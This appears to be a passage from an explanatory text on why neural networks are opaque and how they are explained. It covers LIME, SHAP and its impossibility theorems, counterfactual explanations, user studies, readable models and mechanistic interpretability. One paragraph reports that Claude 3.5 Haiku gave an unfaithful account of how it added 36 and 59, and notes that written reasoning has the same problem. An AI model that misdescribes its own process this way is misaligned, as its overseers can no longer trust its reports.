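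For this toy model, a mathematician can calculate the end point from the starting point. Nobody has a usable formula like this for the individual weights of a realistic network, and Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback might be one reason. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, which carries the usual risks of statistical work. They may design a test to favour the result they hope for, define their concepts loosely, or rely on false assumptions. Other researchers have been unable to reproduce some of the findings.

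A model that learned the same thing from any data would be useless, so some sensitivity to the training data is desirable, but people can't see which differences in the data will matter. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017) showed that an invisible change to a single training image could make the trained model switch its answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples also matters. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it handled new shapes depended on when they switched to the second set.

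Even experts can't predict the results of training from what goes into it. Stein and Raidl also ask whether an explanation of training that works for one dataset would work for others. They leave the question open because they know of no study that has tested it.

Stein and Raidl come close to saying that nobody will ever remove learning opacity. They attribute it to the structure of training rather than to limited access or limited minds, and argue that removing the three features would fundamentally change how machine learning works. They conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They suggest this but don't show it, because people can come to understand a process that has all three features. Their own example of feedback is the Lotka–Volterra model, which describes the rise and fall of predators and prey without following individual animals, and they recommend looking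 for similarly coarse descriptions of training. Limited minds probably also contribute to the opacity, since someone who could run the whole calculation in their head would have no trouble anticipating the result.

### Whether a network's abstractions are beyond us

Fazi, who teaches digital humanities at the University of Sussex, believes that the mismatch goes deeper than size or a tangled training history. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

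1. A deep network builds its own abstractions from data instead of receiving them from a programmer.
2. These abstractions are purely computational, and a human being would not and could not have formed them.
3. To communicate an abstraction, both sides need some common experience.
4. People and computing machines have none.
5. Human and machine abstractions are therefore incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure, and attempts to translate the machine's into ours may find that there is nothing to translate.

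The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where it described lengths with no common unit. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each applied it to successive scientific theories, whose terms may have no equivalents in one another.

Deep networks form their own abstractions, but within tasks that people set. AlphaGo Zero, one of Fazi's examples, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games, but people had invented the game and decided what counts as winning. People also label the scans from which a network learns to recognise a zero. The claim that no human being *could* have formed the network's abstractions needs much more support, because people may be able to learn abstractions that nobody had thought of before.

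The demand for common experience seems too strict as well. A thermal camera detects radiation that nobody can see, yet people learn to read its pictures by pointing it at things they know to be hot or cold. The camera and the people only need to respond to the same objects.

A text from HfG Karlsruhe, a German university of arts and design, distinguishes incommensurability from the much weaker claim that the words of two vocabularies do not pair off one to one. Explaining "umami" to someone who has no word for it may take an analogy, but that does not justify relativism. The text notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Feyerabend's version of incommensurability. Putnam's best-known objection was that people who call a set of concepts untranslatable often go on to describe them at length in their own language.

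Fazi concedes that comparison is possible, though always incomplete, and follows Kuhn in distinguishing translation from interpretation. We may still come to understand a term that has no equivalent in our language. The Greek example also supports her opponents more than it supports her. The side and diagonal of a square have no common unit, but 17/12 of the side is within 0.2% of the diagonal, and 99/70 is within 0.01%. If a partial mapping is possible, the dispute is about how much of a network it can cover, and evidence can help to settle that.

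Suppose researchers found a combination of units in the spam filter that was active whenever an email contained sales talk. If this pattern held on thousands of new emails, and suppressing the combination made the filter let more advertisements through, they would have matched part of the network to a human concept. Researchers who study the internal features of networks look for such matches. A match would matter more if it accounted for a large share of the filter's performance. If people could learn a feature that has no name yet from examples, and then use it to predict the network's outputs on new cases, they would also have acquired the network's abstraction, or something close to it.

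Ratti describes a kind of error that counts slightly against Fazi's view. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by some non-medical detail in the picture. No competent doctor would diagnose cancer that way, but once someone has spotted the detail, anybody can understand what the network was responding to.

Fazi's view would be supported by a case like the one Boge imagines, in which a network does well on many kinds of new data using features that people repeatedly fail to describe or learn, even with good tools and plenty of time. A few years of failure would not be enough, because they would not show whether the features were impossible to find or just hadn't been found yet. The network would also have to be small. Otherwise Søgaard could reply that people failed because there were too many abstractions to take in, not because the abstractions were alien.

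## Explaining one output by its inputs

Even if nobody can describe what the units inside the lender's model respond to, the entries on the plumber's application have familiar names, such as income, debts, deposit and address. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, have therefore developed methods that ignore the inside of a model. The user changes the inputs, records how the output changes, and summarises the results. The summary is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. Many of these methods are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a share of the credit for the output.

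### LIME: a simple formula for similar cases

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and the method works on any model that one can run. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from an email.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
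3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of the features that best fits the recorded outputs, and report how much each feature adds or subtracts.

The two-word spam filter gives an email with both "free" and "meeting" a 38% probability of being spam. Deleting words produces three more versions, with probabilities of 73% ("free" alone), 8% ("meeting" alone) and 27% (neither). If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 31%, adds 38 points for "free" and subtracts 27 for "meeting". For the original email, this sum gives 42%, four points above the filter's 38%.

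Suppose the user decides that an email with neither word is too different from the original to count. The best-fitting sum then adds 30 points for "free" and subtracts 35 for "meeting". This explanation gives "meeting" more weight than "free", the reverse of the first explanation, although the filter and the email are the same.

LIME estimates how the output depends on each feature among similar inputs, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. An email with 200 different words has 2^200 possible versions, so LIME tries a random sample of them. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that repeating the sampling can change the results.

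### Shapley values: dividing up a score

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount by which the winnings rise when he or she joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. In SHAP the members are features, the winnings are the model's output, and a feature "joins" when its actual value replaces a baseline value.

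Consider two very small lending models. Model F gives 10 points for a high income, and 20 more if the applicant also has no debt. Model G gives 20 points for a high income and 10 for having no debt.

| The applicant has | Score under F | Score under G |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| high income only | 10 | 20 |
| no debt only | 0 | 10 |
| both | 30 | 30 |

The applicant in this example has the income and no debt, and the baseline applicant has debt and lacks the income. Under F, if income is counted first it adds 10, and the absence of debt then adds 20. If the absence of debt is counted first it adds nothing, and income then adds 30. Income's share is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20, and the share for having no debt is the average of 20 and 0, which is 10. Under G the order makes no difference, and the shares are again 20 and 10.

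The general formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half. With 20 features there are about a million sets to evaluate, so programs usually take a sample. One common program, KernelSHAP, then fits a weighted sum to the sampled sets, much as LIME does.

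Shapley values divide the difference between an output and the baseline among the features. Both sets of shares above add up to that difference, which is 30.

### The same shares with different consequences

If the applicant with both advantages runs up a debt, her score falls to 10 under F and to 20 under G. If the cut-off is 15, the lender would refuse her under F and accept her under G. But someone who sees only the shares, 20 for income and 10 for having no debt, cannot tell which model the lender uses.

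The attribution is correct. Under F, having no debt adds 20 points for a person with a high income and none for anyone else, and the share of 10 is the average of the two. But this applicant has a high income, so only the 20 applies to her.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is much more general. Their main theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties:

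- A method is complete if the shares always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values well away from the input, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, this means that for any behaviour near the input, the class contains models that behave that way there and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition.

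Suppose an applicant has only the attribution and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. She might adopt a rule, such as "if income has a positive share, conclude that more income helps". Her rule guarantees some minimum probability of a correct answer for every model in which more income helps, and another for every model in which more income hurts. By the theorem, these two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, since it guarantees one half for each. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for every model of the first kind can guarantee at most 10% for the second.

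The proof is easiest to follow with a model that uses only one feature, say age. Completeness then requires age's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If two models each give a 60-year-old a score of 50 and have an average score of 40, age gets +10 in both. Yet around the age of 60, one model's scores might rise by a point a year while the other's fall by a point a year. Adjusting the scores each model gives to people in their twenties can bring both averages to 40 without changing anything near 60, so the attributions can match even though growing older raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because age must get the same attribution as before in a model that ignores every other input.

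This result shows that someone who knows only that a model belongs to a rich class has no guarantee of doing better than a coin flip by using attributions. It does not show that attributions mislead people about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for more than a quarter of the curves.

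The result may not apply if the applicant knows more about the model. If she knows that her lender's model just adds up points, as G does, a share of 10 for having no debt means that a debt would lower her score by 10 points. If she only cares about extremely small changes, she can get the answer from the slope of the model at her own application, though she still may not be able to get it from the shares.

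The most general remedy is to run the model on altered inputs and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes if the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. For ten features at once, it takes roughly 20,000 trials. This smoothness assumption makes direct testing work, but it does not make SHAP reliable.

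### Tests on trained networks

Troublesome models might be rare in practice, so the same researchers trained networks on five standard tables of data, including one of credit applications, and three image collections. They trained ten networks on each and picked 20 test examples. To measure a feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and ran the network each time. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods that use the slope sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

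People use Shapley values to predict the effects of a change, even if nobody designed them for that purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 cancer-trial analysis that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that certain rules about who could join a trial had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

Attributions for images usually take the form of heatmaps that highlight the pixels with the most credit. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They took a network that could recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. The heatmaps from some methods, such as simple gradients, changed a great deal. Those from guided backpropagation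 barely changed when the upper layers were random, and still traced the outlines of the object. A viewer could easily have found them convincing, even though the outlines came from the photograph and not from anything the network had learned.

Different methods can also disagree about the same output, and so can different versions of one method. The shares for model F came from a comparison with an applicant who has neither advantage. If the baseline is instead a population in which half the people have a high income, half have no debt, and the two are unrelated, the average score under F is 10, and the shares become 12.5 for income and 7.5 for having no debt. Under G they become 10 and 5, so the new baseline distinguishes F from G. But it does not distinguish F from a model that gives 25 points for a high income and 15 for no debt, and subtracts 10 from every score. The shares are the same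 under both, although if the applicant ran up a debt, she would score 15 under this model and 10 under F.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they treat an absent feature. Some versions ranked the features similarly, but the version that sets absent features to zero did not agree with those that draw replacements from real data.

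Another version, called the conditional version, fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose a model scores applicants using only income, in a town where everyone with a high income owns a car and nobody else does. Knowing whether someone owns a car is then as good as knowing their income, so the conditional version divides the credit equally between the two, even though the model doesn't use car ownership. That could be useful to someone studying the town, but buying a car would not improve an applicant's score.

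### Counterfactual explanations

If the plumber asks what would have changed the decision, the lender can give her a counterfactual explanation. According to Páez, the format that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed lists the values that produced a score, then other values that would have produced a different score with everything else unchanged. To find those values, a program uses a measure of distance between applications to search for the closest one that the model would classify differently. The lender then reports how the two applications differ.

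If the plumber has a high income and some debt, she scores 10 under model F and misses the cut-off of 15. The lender could write, "If you had had no debt, we would have accepted you." The impossibility theorem does not undermine this statement, because the lender can check it by running the model once. If the lender blamed her debts when the real cause was her postcode, the same check would show that the letter was false.

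The closest alternative depends on how one measures distance. Perhaps the plumber would succeed with a deposit £10,000 larger, or with a deposit £3,000 larger and £2,000 less debt. The first option is closer if distance is the number of entries changed, and the second is closer if it is the total change in pounds. Both explanations are true, and the lender chooses which one the plumber reads.

Some counterfactual explanations are useless as advice. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling a customer to earn a negative amount of money. The paper also reports a test of counterfactual methods on a small, well-known table of flower measurements, using a classifier deliberately chosen because it was prone to creating odd regions where it had seen no training examples. About 18% of the counterfactuals fell in such regions,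 unconnected to any real flower of the class in question. These counterfactuals describe the classifier correctly, but they rely on a quirk that the data don't support.

The phrase "everything else unchanged" is also a problem, because changing one entry can change others. If the plumber borrows money to increase her deposit, her debts rise and the model may refuse her again. Páez cites work by Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, who argue that reliable advice requires knowledge of how the entries affect one another in the real world, but concede that people rarely have it. The lender can promise what the model would do with a different form, but not what will happen when a person tries to make those changes.

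### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even imperfect explanations could help a clerk who is allowed to overrule a model. Ideally, the clerk would follow the model when the explanation looked sensible and overrule it otherwise. Researchers have tested this by giving some people a model's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles about classification tasks. People who received both advice and explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who received advice alone was only 0.09, in data from 7,706 participants, which means a typical person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people with advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, this difference was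 0.05, which could easily be chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The effects of feature attributions (0.11), similar examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not differ reliably from one another.

Averages like these can hide cases where explanations matter. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations made little difference. The reanalysis suggests this was because those explanations contained little useful information that people did not already have.

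Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested explanations in a more realistic setting, professional fraud review. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Each participant saw some cases with different versions of Shapley values and others with no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Reviewers' confidence rose with some versions. With the conditional version, the odds of a reviewer reporting higher confidence were 58% greater than with no explanation. The usual technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations reviewers found clear.

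Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a problem in a clerk whose job is to catch mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, and average accuracy hardly changed.

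Two other reviews are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnosis and four reported no significant change. The explanations may not account for all of that improvement. In one of the studies, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the assistance might have had much the same effect without them.

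*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from the AI, relative to working alone, when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The paper calls this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. A chatbot's explanation may also contain helpful facts about the task without faithfully reporting what produced the answer, so a clerk may decide better after reading it and still not know why the model refused the plumber.

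Do people at least understand a model better when an explanation is faithful? Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a certain short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants had to predict the AI's decision for 20 new lines. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the right stretch:

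| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups could be chance, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55%. So faithfulness matters, but even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed close to guessing, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern that the AI used. A heatmap shows where the important part of the input is, but people must still work out what is important about it.

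### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models they can read. Páez quotes her 2019 claim that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where.

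This argument works best against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual about one applicant or a set of Shapley shares can be entirely true even though it leaves out a great deal. But Rudin's recommendation doesn't depend on the slogan. Models F and G show its appeal, since anyone who can read the rule "10 points for a high income, and 20 more if there is also no debt" doesn't need the Shapley shares.

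A readable model can be about as accurate as a more complex one, despite the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Páez describes a test by Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), who predicted patients' risk of stroke with short lists of if-then rules, about as complex as the scoring systems that doctors already use. The lists were about as accurate as support vector machines, a more complex method, and not substantially worse than random forests.

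That is encouraging for tables of named facts about people, like those lenders have. It is much weaker evidence about photographs, where a short rule about the darkness of individual pixels would mean little. No list of rules can write an essay as a language model does. A lender can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with a readable model by training one on the same past loans and comparing it with the black box on the test set. If the difference is negligible, it is hard to justify using the black box to refuse people mortgages.

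### Whether these outputs are explanations at all

Páez objects to using the word "explanation" for a formula that only approximates a model. He argues that an explanation in science has to be true, and such a formula is not true of the model. He is replying to Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who argued in 2021 that complexity never makes anything impossible to explain. In their view, one can explain a network's output as Hempel explained events, by listing all the weights and input values and deriving the output from them.

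Hempel required general laws for this, but Páez says that a trained model is only a long list of particular numbers. He adds that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, since many different settings predict equally well. This second point seems wrong for a lender that holds its own model. Training could have produced many other networks, but the lender's files record which one it used. The derivation would then be true, but it would help the plumber no more than the clerk's seven-week sum helped the sender of the email.

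Counterfactuals are harder to dismiss, because they can be true and short. Páez objects that they show how to change an output but not why the change works. But on Miller and Lipton's account, an applicant who asks why the lender refused her instead of accepting her wants a relevant difference between the two cases, and "you had debts" supplies one. Páez is right that this explanation of one output would not help the applicant predict what the model will do with her neighbour's application, so she still understands very little about the model's general behaviour.

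Páez prefers to talk about understanding, which he judges by what people can do, such as predicting a model's outputs, correcting it or even gaming it. He cites a 2021 experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues in which people given counterfactuals predicted a system's advice no better than people given no explanation. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor in a case, but did not help them predict the system's advice in new cases. Páez favours surrogate models, which are simple rules or decision trees that roughly imitate the whole of a complex model. He accepts that they are false in places, as long as they are "true enough" for the user's purpose. The journalist who noticed that self-employed people were being refused might find one useful if it imitates the lender's model well for that group.

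*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) also argues that approximations are acceptable, and points out that we already accept them from people. Studies have found that what human experts pay attention to often differs from the reasons they give afterwards, yet we trust experts with a good record. Scientists also learn from simplified theories they know to be partly false. Oh proposes that we treat a post-hoc explanation as true within stated limits and test it. For example, if an attribution method suggests that a medical model relies on a certain protein, biologists can investigate whether the protein plays a part in the disease.

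Oh explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, citing Bilodeau and colleagues. The defence therefore covers only methods that have already passed a test for their intended purpose, and SHAP failed most of the tests Bilodeau and colleagues ran. The comparison with experts is less reassuring for the plumber than for a scientist. A good record may justify trusting an expert's verdict, but it does not make the expert's stated reasons true, and the plumber asked for the reasons. A lender can at least test the stated reasons more easily than a biologist can, by changing the entry given as the reason in the letter and running the model again.

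## Explaining a model by its inner workings

The lender can change the plumber's postcode and run the model again to establish that the postcode led to her refusal, but this doesn't show how the model got from the postcode to the score. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out the steps it carries out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a comparison by Chris Olah of Anthropic between this work and reconstructing readable code from a compiled program. The program was compiled from code that somebody wrote, but a neural network has no such original, so researchers can't be sure in advance that there is anything readable to recover.

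### More features than units

Because a network's representations are distributed, as Humphreys put it, researchers can't read them off unit by unit. They look instead for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that correspond to one concept. These patterns overlap, and a common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so different concepts have to share units.

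In the spam filter with units A and B, adding and subtracting the two units was enough to separate sales talk from urgency. A third feature, such as threats, can share the same two units if the features affect them as follows:

| Feature in the email | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| sales talk | +1 | 0 |
| urgency | −0.5 | +0.87 |
| threats | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying the activity of A and B by the two numbers in a feature's row and adding the results gives a score for that feature, which should be positive if the feature is present. An email with urgency alone scores 1 for urgency and −0.5 for each of the others, so only urgency is positive. With sales talk and urgency together, both score 0.5 and threats score −1, so the signs are still correct. But if an email contains all three, the effects cancel, and the two units have the same activity as if it contained none. Superposition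 works as long as few features occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts.

### Learning a dictionary

Nobody has such a table for a trained network, so researchers train a second model, a sparse dictionary, to find one. They record the network's activity on a very large number of texts. The dictionary has many more features than the network has units, and it has to rebuild the recorded activity by adding up a few features at a time. In its simplest form, training minimises

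rebuilding error + λ · (total activity of the features),

where λ is a number the researchers choose. The second term matters because the first usually leaves several answers open. Suppose A is at 0.5 and B at 0.87. Sales talk and urgency at strength 1 each would produce this, but so would sales talk and urgency at 1.5 and threats at 0.5, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The total is 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so the dictionary settles on the first. If the email really did contain some threats, it would get this wrong.

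In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of features that predicts the output of a layer of units from its input. Replacing the units with these features gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to read. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024, they trained a dictionary of 30 million features. On average, 235 were active at each token (a word or part of a word). The error in reconstructing the layers' outputs was still about 22%.

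A replacement model built to imitate a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

The researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a label may correctly predict when a feature will be active but still be wrong about what the feature does in the network. They also point out that readable features need not be unique, since another dictionary might divide the same activity differently.

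### From features to a graph

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one particular text affect one another and the next token. Each connection has a strength:

strength = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two features.

If an earlier feature has an activity of 2 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to the later feature. Strengths add up this simply only because Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine which tokens pass information to which others. The graph can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. It also contains error terms, which nobody can interpret, for everything the dictionary failed to rebuild.

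Even a short text can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts, and the smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand until the diagram fits on a page.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they gave the model an unfinished statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly completed it with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut alongside these two steps.

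The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervening on the original. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku and switched on "California" features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two steps, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name the capital of California.

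Joshi and colleagues explain what such a test can show. If it shows only that some internal activity predicts when a model will refuse a request, the activity contains information about refusals that the model may not use. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusals under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the activity is the only mechanism for refusing, or that it will work the same way on new kinds of request.

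### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Schoolchildren learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Haiku also gives 95, but when Ameisen and colleagues traced the calculation they found no carrying. Several routes ran side by side, and the two easiest to describe worked roughly like this:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
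- The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which in turn activates one for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer, although neither could alone. The result is still correct if the estimate is off by as much as four.

The feature for the pair "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs an intermediate step of this kind for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to recognise every pair of digits that adds up to 5, directly from the digits. Write s(1,4) for the amount by which the pair 1 and 4 passes the threshold. Because each digit contributes separately,

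s(1,4) + s(2,3) = s(1,3) + s(2,4).

Both pairs add up to 5, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs avoid this problem, and a later feature can collect all the pairs with the same sum.

To test the trace, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the opposite of their normal activity. When they did this to the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The last digit matched that of 9 + 9, while the estimate of the sum's size hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for a second number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92, because 6 + 6 is 12. They warn readers not to make too much of the exact numbers. The experiments confirm that the two routes are largely separate,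 but they don't confirm every detail of the diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 and 9" feature was also active in texts that contain no sums. For example, it was active in a reference list just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can get the last digit of that year by adding 36 to a founding date just before 1960. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This makes it much less likely that the label fits the arithmetic examples only by coincidence.

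They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the school method, including the carried 1, but the graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data. The answer was a good account of how a person might add 36 and 59, but it was not faithful, because it did not describe how the model had produced 95. Researchers have found the same problem in the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

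### How much the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist and don't claim that the mechanisms are typical. In about half the poems they examined, for instance, they found features for a rhyming word before the model had begun the line that would end with it. In the other half, the dictionary may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned the rhyme.

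Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more generally and found a correlation of 0.72 between the strength of the influence a graph shows between two features and the measured effect of switching the first one off. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps are less trustworthy than short ones.

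*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and reports much the same limits as these 2025 results. Researchers often find one mechanism that contributes to a behaviour but can't tell whether it is sufficient or how many others contribute. The work also requires far more resources as models grow and behaviour becomes more complex. Most methods for finding circuits, the groups of connected parts responsible for a behaviour, explain why a model produced a single token. A graph for the "no" in a letter of refusal wouldn't explain how the model composed the whole letter, let alone how it completed a task that took several hours.

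Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it either. If engineers disable one part of a model, other parts may take over its function, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues regard all of these as open problems, not fundamental barriers. They may be right, but this is an expectation based on active research, and nobody has yet shown that the methods will scale.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a different kind of tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a language model into words. It estimates how a small change at that point would affect the final layer, then uses the model's own output step to turn the result into likely words. The researchers found a small, changing set of unspoken words that name concepts the model is working with. These words are neither simply copied from the input nor about to appear in the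 output.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment on a model processing Spanish text. The model seemed to have two routes for using the fact that the text was in Spanish. One supported automatic processing of the text, and the other let the model report the language and reason flexibly about it. The researchers could disrupt the second without disrupting the first.

Outside reactions have been mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, concludes that the lens is clearly finding something significant. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the lens with an older method, the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate activity into words without the first step. The new lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller of two GPT-2 models, and did better at one of 23 layers of the other. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current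 standards, so these results are weak evidence about the large models for which Anthropic developed the lens, but they do suggest that the method won't work on every model.

Some work also aims at longer stretches of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary report on dictionaries that average a model's activity over a whole turn of a conversation.

### Plausible findings in untrained networks

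In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to react, because it tested so many small regions that some were bound to appear to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks similarly produce plausible findings about networks that have learned nothing.

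In one demonstration, researchers replaced all the trained weights in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random numbers. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal activity that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several patterns passed the usual test of statistical significance. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, and it could tell positive from negative better than chance.

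The first result, like the salmon's, is a false positive that comes from making many comparisons, and a standard correction would remove it. The probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so the network's activity still depends on whether a review contained "wonderful" or "dreadful". A probe can learn to detect this difference even though the network has learned nothing about praise.

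The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random copies of itself. A researcher applies the same method to, say, 100 copies with random weights and counts how many give a result at least as good as the trained network's. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that do as well) / (1 + number of random copies).

If three copies out of 100 do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. On film reviews, probes on all of the trained BERT's layers did much better than guessing, but by this test the layers no longer stood out from the copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers stood out.

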